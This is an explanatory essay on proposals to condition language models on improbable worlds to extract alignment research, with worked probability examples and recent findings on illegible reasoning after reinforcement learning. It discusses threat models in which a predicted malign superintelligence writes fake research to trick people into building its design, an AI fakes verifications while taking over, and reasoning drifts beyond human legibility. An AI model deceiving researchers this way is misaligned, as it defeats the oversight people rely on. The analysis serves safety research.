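# Can conditioning a language model on improbable worlds yield superhuman research?

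## What does it mean to condition a language model on an improbable world?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To make one, engineers split an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the internet, into short units called tokens, and adjust a neural network until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. This stage is called pre-training, and the network it produces, before any further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation, is called a base model. A base model is one kind of predictor, which is a model that outputs the text or other data most likely to appear given the information it has.

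A predictor can continue text from circumstances that never arose. In 2022 a small group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed using this to produce research. They would describe a world in which people had already done the research and have the predictor write what those people wrote, rather than train a machine to pursue research goals.

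Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) describes the most extravagant version. In it, humanity bans work on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and spends 2% of GDP on the alignment problem. This continues until the year 4000, when researchers announce a solution and produce a textbook with proofs, which other people then spend a century checking. The description ends where the textbook begins, and the predictor writes the textbook. Jermyn's world is improbable because nobody knows how to specify a probable one in that much detail. He did not claim that solving alignment is improbable in itself.

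### Prediction as inference

The description of such a world is a condition, meaning information that the predictor takes as given. Without a condition, the model defines a probability P(text) for every possible stretch of writing. With one, it defines

P(text | condition) = P(text and condition) / P(condition)

Conditioning a language model on an improbable world means applying the ordinary rule of conditional probability. We discard every case in which the condition fails and rescale the probabilities of the remaining cases so that they sum to one.

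Text has causes, and this is where the method gets its power. Somebody in some situation wrote each document, and the document is evidence about the situation. Let h stand for a possible hidden state of the world: who the author is, what the author knows, what year it is. The same probability then splits into two parts:

P(text | condition) = Σ P(text | h, condition) × P(h | condition), summed over all h

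where P(h | condition) is proportional to P(condition | h) × P(h). In words, weight each hidden state by how common it is and by how readily it would give rise to the condition, then write what would follow under each state, in proportion to its weight. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the fullest statement of the proposal, call the first step back inference.

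As an example with invented numbers, suppose a collection holds three kinds of document about AI alignment. We condition first on the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and then on that title plus the name of a respected research group.

| Kind of document | In the collection | With the title | With title and group's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| General overview | 900,000 | 900 | 9 |
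| Joke or story | 50,000 | 250 | 1 |
| Serious attempt at a solution | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

Serious attempts make up about 0.1% of the collection. The title raises their share to 8% (100 of 1,250), though an overview is still by far the most likely continuation. The group's name raises it to 75% (30 of 40), but this condition is much less probable. About one document in 24,000 satisfies it, compared with about one in 760 for the title.

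The model also infers earlier events from later ones. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that if someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, if we condition a model on the start of a research project and have it predict the outcome a year later, it has to infer what happened in between. It may infer events that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning on Hubinger leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. But if its information included the fact that he grew up there, it might infer that he left because of an earthquake, and would then predict text from a city after an earthquake.

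A conditioned language model produces a likely outcome rather than the best one. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gives the example of asking for a great many paperclips, where the result is a person going to a shop to buy them, not a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Much of the argument that the method is safe depends on this tendency towards ordinary outcomes.

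A reader of the forum version of the 2023 paper found this picture implausibly strong. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they did not expect to find an explicit network of probabilities or a literal back inference inside a neural network either, and that both are ways of thinking about how a predictor might behave. They also list other things a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent that only pretends to predict. The proposal assumes that the model is none of these. It also assumes that the model is myopic, meaning it makes each output the best prediction available and never adjusts an early output to make later ones easier to predict.

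Hubinger and colleagues argue against the view that the model imitates only a single author. People write in response to their surroundings, so a model that predicts them well must also represent those surroundings to some extent. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how detailed the representation has to be, and Hubinger and colleagues expect its fidelity to decrease with distance from the author.

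### The camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes a model trained to predict the footage from a camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a suitable screen in front of the lens, the footage is the same as if the vault were undisturbed. The model's output is therefore the same in both cases, however accurate the model is.

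Hubinger and colleagues apply this to language models, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data. People write things down, some of that writing reaches the internet, a developer scrapes and filters the pages, and software splits them into tokens. The predictor models both the world and this process. If something leaves no trace in this process, we can't use a prompt to ask for it, and it won't appear in the output.

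One can therefore condition only on what the camera could pick up. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, to distinguish it from conditioning on a fact about the world that may explain the observation. Jermyn had already made the distinction with an example in the discussion under his first post. He thought one could condition on newspapers reporting that "BigLab" has solved the alignment problem, but not on BigLab having solved it, because he saw no way to express that as input to a model. A commenter pointed out that the newspapers would read the same if BigLab had made a mistake, or if a deceptive AI had led it into one, and Jermyn fully agreed.

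The invented table has the same problem. Its thirty serious attempts include both correct and wrong solutions, and if both kinds carry the title and the group's name equally often, conditioning on the title and name does not favor the correct ones.

More observations help, as another of Jermyn's prompts shows. It introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", and has her answer questions. If she does well on a set of test problems, she might be what she claims to be, or she might be an overconfident person who got lucky or an AI with its own aims that is playing along. Adding that Alice has proved 132 theorems, with the proofs attached, makes the lucky person much less likely. But the proofs can't show that she is far better than the best living mathematicians, because the people writing the prompt can attach only proofs they have. Jermyn would therefore add that she has solved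 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers confirmed the solutions. The model is still conditioned only on observations, though, and an Alice who had secretly taken over the world could have faked all ten confirmations. Jermyn's remedy is to ask her for some of the proofs and check them in the real world, which works well for mathematics but less well for research whose results no program can verify.

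### How to impose a condition

The simplest way to condition a language model is with a prompt, the text that the model continues. *Strategy for Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) sketches how a prompt might describe a whole world. The user would write press statements, news articles and research papers as they would read if every country had suddenly agreed to work on alignment, then end with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" for the model to continue from.

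Formally, a prompt is a narrow kind of condition that fixes certain tokens and leaves the rest free. *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* (Jermyn, 2022) notes that many useful conditions do not have this form. For example, no fixed string of words is equivalent to the condition that a text never involves violence. Readers objected that a well-chosen prompt can approximate most such conditions. Jermyn partly agreed, saying that one can impose any condition by generating texts and discarding those that fail it, and that the difficulty is how many one has to discard. Some conditions are still impractical to impose. It is easy to check whether a text opens with the factors of a very large number, but practically impossible to find such a text by sampling unless someone already knows the factors.

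Another weakness of prompts is that their contents can be faked. If "2030" appears only in the prompt, as Johannes Treutlein (2022) observes in *Training Goals for Large Language Models*, nothing distinguishes a text from 2030 from one by someone today pretending to write in 2030. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest labelling documents. During pre-training, developers would insert each document's true web address and date at random points in its text, so that the model learns to treat these labels as reliable. Later they could set the label to a trusted site and a date of their choosing. The scheme requires that developers never mislabel a document in training. False labels afterwards should do no harm, provided the model has learned to predict its training data and not every stream of text that resembles it. Even then, a label is one more observation that someone could have faked.

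The last way is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples or rewards. Under certain assumptions, this also amounts to conditioning.

### Two prompts from 2023

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the method with two outputs of text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. They ran it at temperature zero, where the model always produces the most probable next token, and report that each output came from their first attempt.

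The first prompt was a bare heading, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model generated text saying that there is unfortunately no single solution, that the problem is complex and multifaceted, and that the first step is to define the goals of the system. This is quite a good prediction, because most documents with such a heading would not contain a solution, and in 2023 none contained one.

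For the second prompt, they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same heading. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. This time the continuation began like a paper, with an introduction to the problem, the claim that "this report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem", and a promise of principles and strategies.

Neither output came close to a solution. In the second, the label changed what the text claimed to be, and that claim is the only change we can observe. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they had elicited an article that *claims* to solve alignment, and that they could not tell whether it was the best attempt the model could make. The result is also confounded because text-davinci-003 was not a base model. OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback, and some of its tendency to attempt the task may come from that training. When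 Hubinger and colleagues tried some of these prompts on the original base model, davinci, it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised passages, although it too seemed to predict that no real solution would follow the bare heading.

The two examples show that a few words about the source can shift a model from one kind of document to another. They are not evidence that the shift brings out knowledge that would otherwise be absent from the model's output. Both outputs are from several model generations ago.

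### Who proposed it, and why

Several people contributed to the idea. Jermyn wrote his first post in response to a short note in which Hubinger asked whether different conditions could reveal if a simulated character like Alice was deceptive. On 18 July 2022 Treutlein and Jose, both mentored by Hubinger, published their own posts. Treutlein credited the main idea behind his to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, and Jose credited the strategy to a writer known as Janus. Three days later, in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn (2022) considered a date much closer than the year 4000. He reasoned that even if a model cannot generalise to worlds very unlike its training data, one might still ask it for the contents of an alignment research forum five years ahead. The February 2023 paper, by Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton, combined these ideas.

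Their motive was safety. Treutlein hoped that a myopic predictor would not aim to influence the world, and that a distribution over text would be easier to train into a model than human values or intentions. Hubinger and colleagues thought prediction was the simplest goal to aim for in training, and so the one a model was most likely to end up with. They called conditioning the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" out of language models, a modest ceiling compared with two thousand years of research.

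One commenter on Jermyn's first post thought a model that simulates whole worlds was science fiction, and asked why, if the description only primes the model, using it would be any safer than asking for the textbook directly. Jermyn replied that he used "simulation" loosely, to mean that the model predicts observations *as if* they came from a simulation. He also said that asking a next-token predictor a question doesn't guarantee a true answer. This second point applies better to base models than to the assistants that companies have since trained to answer questions.

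The more serious difficulty came from inside the group, and Lucassen and Hubinger called it the central puzzle. Getting results much better than our own world is on track to produce requires conditioning on an unlikely scenario, and the less likely the scenario, the weaker the presumption that people brought it about. At some point an AI working behind the scenes becomes the better explanation, and the predictor will then write what that AI would write. Two questions remain open. The first is how unlikely the scenario can be before that happens. The second is whether the research a predictor can produce within that limit is worth having when developers can train agents on research tasks directly.

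## How far above present human work was the method meant to reach?

Research can be superhuman in several ways. It may be better than a typical expert would produce, or better than any living expert could. It may be ordinary in quality but done faster than people could do it, such as five years of a good team's results in an afternoon. Or it may be research that no conceivable group of people could produce, however long they worked.

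Hubinger and colleagues hoped for all of these except work beyond the ability of any conceivable group. They apply the phrase "slightly superhuman" to single tasks, so it covers more than it seems to. They still use it for a system that repeatedly simulates worlds full of slightly superhuman researchers for very long periods. By that definition, a library holding a thousand years of research would qualify if people could have done each piece of work in it.

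### The max-human limit

Hubinger and colleagues think that, without special precautions, conditioning becomes unsafe as soon as a user asks for more than a median human would produce. Careful conditions might raise that limit to a level they call max human, the most that any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, "say e.g. five years". Above that level, the predictor would almost certainly attribute the work to an AI, and they give up on getting such work safely by conditioning alone.

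They are inconsistent about the time limit, which matters a great deal. When they discuss safety, "max human" means whatever any conceivable group could do, with no deadline. They apply the five-year limit only when they argue that the method can compete with its rivals. Jermyn's textbook, the product of two thousand years of research, falls within the version with no deadline but needs 400 times as long as the five-year version allows. The five-year version is the one worth testing, because a limit that allows unlimited time rules out very little.

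They accept that the method stops working at some level of capability, but hope that the first language models able to transform the world will fall below that level and that people can then use those models to align the next ones. For this to work, some task must be too hard for a median human, feasible for an ideal team in five years, and important enough to substantially change the danger from AI. Their candidates include alignment research itself, arguments that would persuade rival developers to slow down, and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain in software). They admit it is somewhat unclear how anyone would then use an emulated brain to reduce the danger.

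The model's ability sets a separate limit, because no condition can bring out research that the network is unable to produce. Asking for such research anyway makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the result. Hubinger and colleagues want users to ask for exactly as much as the model can do. They suggest listing conditions from the most to the least likely, measuring the quality of the output at each step, and stopping when the quality no longer improves. "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad prompt under this rule until a model exists that could write one. Applying the rule requires someone who can tell better research from worse.

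### From one researcher's good days to the year 4000

The mildest proposal conditions the model on a world very close to ours. Hubinger and colleagues imagine it predicting a single researcher who slept well and is in a good mood. They think researchers differ so much between their best and worst days that a long run of best days would be very useful for designing experiments, criticising arguments or writing code. The gain would come from the number of good days, since no day's work would exceed what the researcher can already do.

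Jermyn suggests asking the model for the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post alignment work, as it will stand in five years. This requires a later date but no unusual event. If five years seems long enough for a dangerous AI to appear, the user can choose a shorter period. The user can also condition on researchers having spent more time on whatever the user considers most important. I think Jermyn's most practical idea here is to ask the people at the end of the five years what they wish they had worked on instead. From their answers, we would learn the weaknesses of a research programme before anyone in our world had spent years on it.

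A user could run such requests many times in parallel. Twenty runs would yield a hundred years' worth of forum posts, though no line of thought in them would be longer than five years. That suits a problem that divides into many independent parts. If alignment instead needs one long chain of discoveries, the user has to describe a world in which powerful AI arrives later. Jermyn rejected the alternative of telling the model that the five-year results exist today and asking for five years more, because research that appears from nowhere is strong evidence that an AI wrote it.

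Jermyn's mildest way to do that is a United States ban on exporting machine learning chip designs. American companies design most of these chips and have them made abroad, so a ban would delay production for a few years while new factories were built at home. Jermyn considered this a fairly mild condition because the country has a record of protectionism. Hubinger and colleagues add harsher ones, including a solar flare, a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, and a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time.

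Jermyn also considered conditioning on a change in human values. For example, a religion might arise that sees dignity only in the fruits of human work, and societies might then turn from AI research to space exploration. He would condition first on a delay in AI, then on the change in values, about a month at a time. If he reversed the order, the sudden and convenient shift in values would look like the work of a hidden AI.

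The year-4000 textbook was meant to reach furthest above present human work. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn worried that two thousand years might not be enough. The most likely world matching his description would then be one where people were confused or somebody had built an AI after all. He proposed generating several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and checking their proofs with software built in our world. He also conceded that a lot depends on the model staying accurate whatever condition it is given.

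A reader asked whether the prediction would begin at the dawn of history, in the year 2000, or when a researcher has the decisive idea. The same reader pointed out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does so without simulating the folding. This is a serious difficulty for the more ambitious worlds. If the model begins with the writing of the book, it must work out the contents itself, without two thousand years of simulated research to draw on. If it does simulate the research, it needs enough computation to do so. Another reader doubted that a model able to simulate a thousand years would arrive before dangerous AI did. Jermyn replied that a clever model could take shortcuts, so that doubling the length of the history would less than double the computation, but he was not confident about whether such a model or dangerous AI would come first.

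### Would it cost more than the alternatives?

A safe method does little good if other developers can get more from an unsafe one for the same money. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want their proposal to meet two standards. Implementation competitiveness means the method costs no more to build and run than rival methods. Performance competitiveness means that, if the method works, its results are as good as those of its rivals.

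They argue that developers already do most of what conditioning requires. The most capable models of early 2023 were language models, and pre-training took the vast majority of the computing. They guess that fine-tuning mainly directs abilities that pre-training has already produced. If a fine-tuned model is still a predictor under some condition, careful conditioning is a variation on standard practice. Choosing conditions carefully adds some work, but predicting a human researcher may be a simpler target than the helpful, harmless and honest assistant that companies were trying to build. If fine-tuning turns the predictor into something else, however, developers would have to stop fine-tuning or change it substantially, and none of the paper's safety methods would apply to the resulting models.

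They also expect that developers may need interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to confirm that a model is a predictor. They do not count this against the method, because any other safe use of language models would need the same tools. But this compares the method only with other safe ones, and developers could also choose methods that skip the check.

The guess about fine-tuning has not held up well. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) attributes the recent gains in reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and training makes successful outputs more likely. The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Sullivan and Koller cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that it only draws out reasoning already present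 in the base model, and Liu and colleagues (2025), who found new behaviour when the tasks were new to the model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests how both could be right. Its models solved puzzles by writing out sequences of moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified the correct move. On harder ones, it more often surfaced correct moves that had been absent before, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often. The models were very small, including some with 20 and 50 million parameters, so the result is only suggestive for large systems. Still, frontier research is more like the hard puzzles than the easy ones, and the guess that fine-tuning adds nothing new looks weakest on hard puzzles.

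### Would it work as well?

Hubinger and colleagues' standard for performance is that careful conditioning should achieve anything that anyone else can do with a language model. They admit that it can't, because they allow the model to predict only humans, possibly augmented ones, and not other AI systems. They claim parity only up to the highest level of human capability.

Even below that limit, an agent might have the advantage of making long-term plans. They reply that people make plans too, so a model that predicts people will produce plans. A predicted human assistant would also claim to be human, which would mislead users, though this matters more for a chatbot than for a research paper. They suggest predicting a human who pretends to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers, but warn that such odd conditions could lead the model to predict an AI author again.

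Another objection is that training rewards a language model mostly for predicting wording, and much less for predicting the ideas that make research valuable. The model's loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token, so every synonym and comma counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research paper has 5,000 tokens, that wording and layout add an average of one bit of loss per token, and that the paper's main idea adds 20 bits. Wording and layout then account for 5,000 of the 5,020 bits. By contrast, an agent rewarded for solving the research problem has no reason to use capacity on predicting commas.

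Hubinger and colleagues expect this handicap to be small. Wording is easier to predict than ideas, so a model soon learns most of what it can about wording, and further improvement has to come from elsewhere. A prompt that fixes the format and the author's voice also leaves fewer choices of wording to predict. Both points seem right, but they rest on reasoning about the loss, not on a measurement of how much capacity a model wastes.

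Agents may also manage their own attention better than predictors do. Predicting a person who could solve a problem doesn't help if the model uses its limited computation on the wrong details. The reply is that good prediction requires the same skill. To predict tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum, a model can't represent the whole world equally well and must concentrate on what affects those posts. This answers the objection about performance but reduces safety somewhat, because the predictor now contains a process that aims to use its own resources efficiently, and developers have to make sure that this process has the right aim.

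Hubinger and colleagues find the objection from written reasoning hardest to answer. A model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, can solve problems that it cannot solve in one pass. They say this is because the steps make it more likely that the model is predicting a good reasoner, and because splitting a hard prediction into easier ones gives the model more computation. A model could get both benefits while predicting a human reasoner. But it also has to divide the problem into steps, and the best way to do that depends on who will solve them. A person might break a proof into steps that suit human memory and intuition, but some of those steps might be hard for a model and others unnecessary.

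Hubinger and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to condition on people whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, but such people sound much like an AI. The other is to predict a person whose explicit task is to divide problems to suit an AI, but that task implies a world that contains AIs. They call this "overall a serious problem".

### Reasoning that people find hard to follow

If human ways of reasoning do handicap a model, reinforcement learning should tend to move models away from them, since it rewards the answer regardless of how the reasoning is written. There are signs that it does. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, uncovered by the evaluation group METR, in which fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear in the middle of a programming task. They also report that Arun Jose, who wrote one of the 2022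 proposals for conditioning, found in 2025 that frontier reasoning models sometimes produce illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so the text seems to have been useful to the models even though people couldn't understand it.

Sullivan and Koller tested the effect of training directly. They trained three small base models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning on the final answer alone, and five times with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, for a total of 30 runs.

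To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they cut each chain of thought at ten evenly spaced points, from nothing up to nine-tenths of its length. Three other small models read each fragment without the question and predicted the original model's answer. A prediction counted as successful if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The legibility gap in the table is the area between the two curves, and a negative gap means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation.

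| Base model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The gaps hardly changed when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They attribute the exception to what each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and their language drifted as they did. For example, one model trained by reinforcement learning referred to the cost of a dog, which the problem never gives, instead of the cost of grooming it. Models from separate Llama and Gemma runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which suggests that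 each run drifted in its own direction.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems, and one side of the comparison has only a single model. The accuracy results also do not support the idea that human-like reasoning is a handicap. Llama and Gemma reasoned less legibly after reinforcement learning and also got fewer answers right than the versions that imitated worked solutions. Qwen got more right after reinforcement learning, with no loss of legibility.

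The evidence from more capable models is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. They showed increasingly long portions of each chain to two much weaker models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, though the correlation was weak (−0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the three most accurate, ranked first. The measure also doesn't quite fit the question here, because an expert who skips obvious steps is hard for a beginner to follow but still reasons like a human.

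The most direct evidence that making reasoning more humanlike can reduce performance comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. Its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. But bilingual people also mix languages, as Sullivan and Koller point out, so the penalty may have suppressed behavior that was already humanlike.

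Sullivan and Koller also offer a proof that such a cost is unavoidable. They define language drift as the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between what people would write and what the model writes:

drift(model) = average over questions x of KL( human(· | x) ‖ model(· | x) )

They prove that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The highest reward goes to a model that always gives the answer most likely to be correct. That model gives zero probability to other answers that people sometimes write, which makes its drift infinite. Moving a little closer to it can therefore always raise the expected reward, but the drift grows without bound. They have not yet tested this result experimentally.

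The proof establishes less about prose than it appears to. Suppose people solve a problem 60% of the time, and a model writes only their successful solutions, in the same relative proportions. Everything it writes is something a person would write, yet its drift is infinite because it never makes the mistakes people make the other 40% of the time. Conditioning a perfect predictor of humans on a correct answer would produce exactly this model. Measured in the opposite direction, from the model to the humans, the divergence is only −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 nats.

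Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift in their sense can come entirely from the answers. They respond with the case of a problem so hard that human reasoning about it nearly always goes wrong. They argue that if a model keeps writing that reasoning but ends with correct answers, its words can no longer mean what they meant to people. That follows only if the model keeps writing typical human reasoning, whereas a conditioned predictor would shift towards the rare attempts that succeed. The divergence in the opposite direction would grow as those attempts became rarer, reaching about 13.8 nats if one in a million succeeded. The predictor would have no human reasoning to shift towards only if no group of people would ever find the solution, and a request for that solution would exceed the max-human limit.

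## How improbable can the condition be before an AI becomes the likelier author?

A predictor can stop writing as a human long before human success becomes impossible, because an AI only has to be the more likely author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on an exceptionally strong chess game. If the game dates from 1990, the players were most likely exceptional people, but if it dates from 2022, a computer almost certainly played it.

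They saw a small sign of this kind of inference in text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model. Under the heading "The future of AI", it wrote some conventional paragraphs about jobs and misuse, then added that an AI had written the article. When they instead asked for the author before any article, the model filled in "Sophia". It may have inferred from its own prose that an AI was writing. But OpenAI had already trained this model on human feedback, which could have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and the same prompt later produced different text.

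### The trade-off

Take a condition such as "a full solution to the alignment problem appears next year". Three quantities decide who the likely author is:

- a is the predictor's probability that an AI powerful enough to arrange this observation already exists.
- s is the probability that such an AI, if it exists, would arrange it.
- h is the probability that people would produce it if no such AI exists.

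The AI explanation has probability as, and the human explanation has probability (1 − a)h. Dividing the first by their sum gives

P(AI author | condition) = as / (as + (1 − a)h)

The formula leaves out fiction, which is a third possible explanation. It also leaves out the case where the AI exists but does nothing and people produce the observation. Including that case changes (1 − a)h to (1 − as)h, which makes almost no difference when a is small.

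Suppose that a is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1, so that the AI would certainly arrange whatever the user asks for.

| Chance that people alone would produce it (h) | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The two explanations are equally likely when h = as/(1 − a), here about 1 in 10,000. Below this probability floor, an AI is the likelier explanation for the condition. At the floor, half of the outputs already come from a predicted AI, so a user who will accept only a 1% risk needs h to be at least about 99 times that value.

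The probabilities in the formula are the predictor's, and the user's may differ. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predictor whose advanced understanding of international politics leads it to consider a major nuclear war extremely unlikely. A user who thinks of nuclear war as a fairly ordinary risk could condition on it without noticing that its probability is below the floor. Hubinger and colleagues also expect *a* to be quite high by the time anyone has built a predictor this capable, if only because nobody can be sure what other laboratories have built in secret.

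How much risk is worth taking depends on how likely the alternative is to succeed. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* says never to condition on an event less probable than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding by other means. If another plan has an even chance of working, the limit equals the odds of a manipulative AI. If the other plan would work nine times in ten, the limit is nine times higher, and if it would work once in ten, nine times lower. Lucassen and Hubinger do not recommend going near this limit, since doing so would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

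They also compare asking a predictor for the results of a plan with carrying out the plan. Let c be the plan's chance of success and n the predictor's probability that no manipulative AI exists. Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c, while asking for a world in which it succeeded gives a human-made result with probability nc/(nc + 1 − n). With n at 0.9999 and c at 1%, asking works 99% of the time, compared with 1% for carrying out the plan. Asking is more likely to succeed whenever n exceeds 1/(2 − c), which is about one half when c is small. These figures make the method look better than it is, because they assume a predictor accurate enough to write down the solution that the successful people would have found. They also count every failure as equally bad.

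### Why a weak predictor could still be dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the likelier author could be a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person and with aims that conflict with ours. An AI that was only a capable research assistant might not be a problem. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest why a malign superintelligence might write alignment research. After taking control of its own world, it could spend a small part of its resources on a thousand years of fake research. People in a world without it might then use a predictor to look for that kind of research, and build a machine that the AI had designed.

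This can go wrong even if no such AI exists and the training data contains no example. If the predictor rates the story as the best explanation of its prompt, it will write the fake research itself. A good predictor always assigns some probability to a malign superintelligence, and a surprisingly good solution raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to imitate malign superintelligences before any real one exists.

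"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that even a weak predictor is a risk, because it only has to know that malign superintelligences are possible and guess what one would publish. The paper compares it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. It argues that nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even with only human abilities behind it, and that hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

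The comparison shows that the output would be untrustworthy, but not that reading it would be disastrous. The imitator can hide only flaws it can devise, and careful reviewers have some chance of finding a flaw devised by a mind no better than their own. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless plan as if reading a single such output were always fatal. This precaution is reasonable for a very capable predictor but probably too strict for a weak one.

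Their own analysis implies that conditioning works only in a world that was going to be safe anyway, because the predictor gives malign AI a high probability when malign AI really is likely. To reduce the overall danger, the user has to find conditions that make human authorship more likely than it would be by default.

### Would the AI arrange it, and could people have done it?

The table assumes that s is 1. Jermyn pointed out in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* that the results depend heavily on this assumption. The hidden AI has to anticipate what people in another world will choose to condition on. If it guesses correctly only one time in a hundred, s is at most 0.01, and a request with an h of 1 in 10,000 carries a risk of 1% instead of 50%. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that the floor falls with s.

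Jermyn hoped to make the user's condition harder for an AI to guess. The user could choose at random among ten equally good conditions, or among a thousand weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction. Lucassen replied with an example. Suppose four events would each help, only one of them can happen, and each has a probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, an AI that has to guess will match it a quarter of the time, so the odds of an AI author rise by a factor of 1/4 ÷ 1/8, or two. But the user could simply have conditioned on any one of the four happening, which has a probability of 1/2 and also doubles the odds. Randomising therefore had no advantage over the vaguer condition. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that a user should choose the least specific condition that suffices, although Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea.

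Their exchange covers deliberate randomising but doesn't give a value for s. The AI must also want influence outside its own world and be able to make the written record fit. If it has a one in ten chance of wanting this, a one in ten chance of foreseeing the request, and is certain to succeed after that, s is again 0.01. Neither Jermyn nor Lucassen estimated these probabilities, and setting s to 1 is a worst case.

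Users can also underestimate h if they estimate how likely today's researchers are to solve alignment next year while holding the rest of the world fixed, which the predictor doesn't do. Hubinger and colleagues note that, given unusually good research dated to the present, the predictor might infer a world where the field is further along.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's field has one chance in ten million of finding a solution next year, while a field twenty years ahead of ours has one chance in ten. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a history in which the field is that far ahead, h is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than the direct estimate. This works only when the prompt leaves the history open. Filling the prompt with the field's real papers up to last week rules out the more advanced world.

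### Long research from short runs

A user can make several modest requests instead of one enormous one. The risk then depends on whether each request builds on the previous answer.

Suppose the user asks for an unusually productive year of research, for which h is 1 in 100. The user then does what Jermyn warned against, telling the predictor that this research already exists today and asking for another such year. Research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the combined h is at most 1 in 10,000. The probability that an AI has been faking everything from the start stays at 1 in 10,000 however many steps the user takes. An AI author is therefore at least as likely as a human one after two steps, and the probability of an AI author reaches 99% after three.

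Hubinger and colleagues add that this can't go on forever, because the predictor will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. They see a risk in this, because the predictor it considers the most likely author might not be aligned. The problem rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which people split a hard question into smaller ones and pass answers from one step to the next. Training the model on the combined answers would worsen the problem by adding more AI-written text to its training data. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists how to chain runs safely as an open problem.

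Separate runs avoid the compounding if no run uses the results of another. Suppose a plan has two independent steps, each with an h of 1 in 100. If a single run is asked for both steps, the author is human half of the time. If each step gets its own run, the author is human 99% of the time for each step, and about 98% of the time for both. Splitting can also lower the chance of human authorship, because each additional run could have an AI author. With one easy step (90%), one hard step (10%) and a 10% prior probability of a manipulative AI, both steps have a human author 45% of the time with one run and 42% with two.

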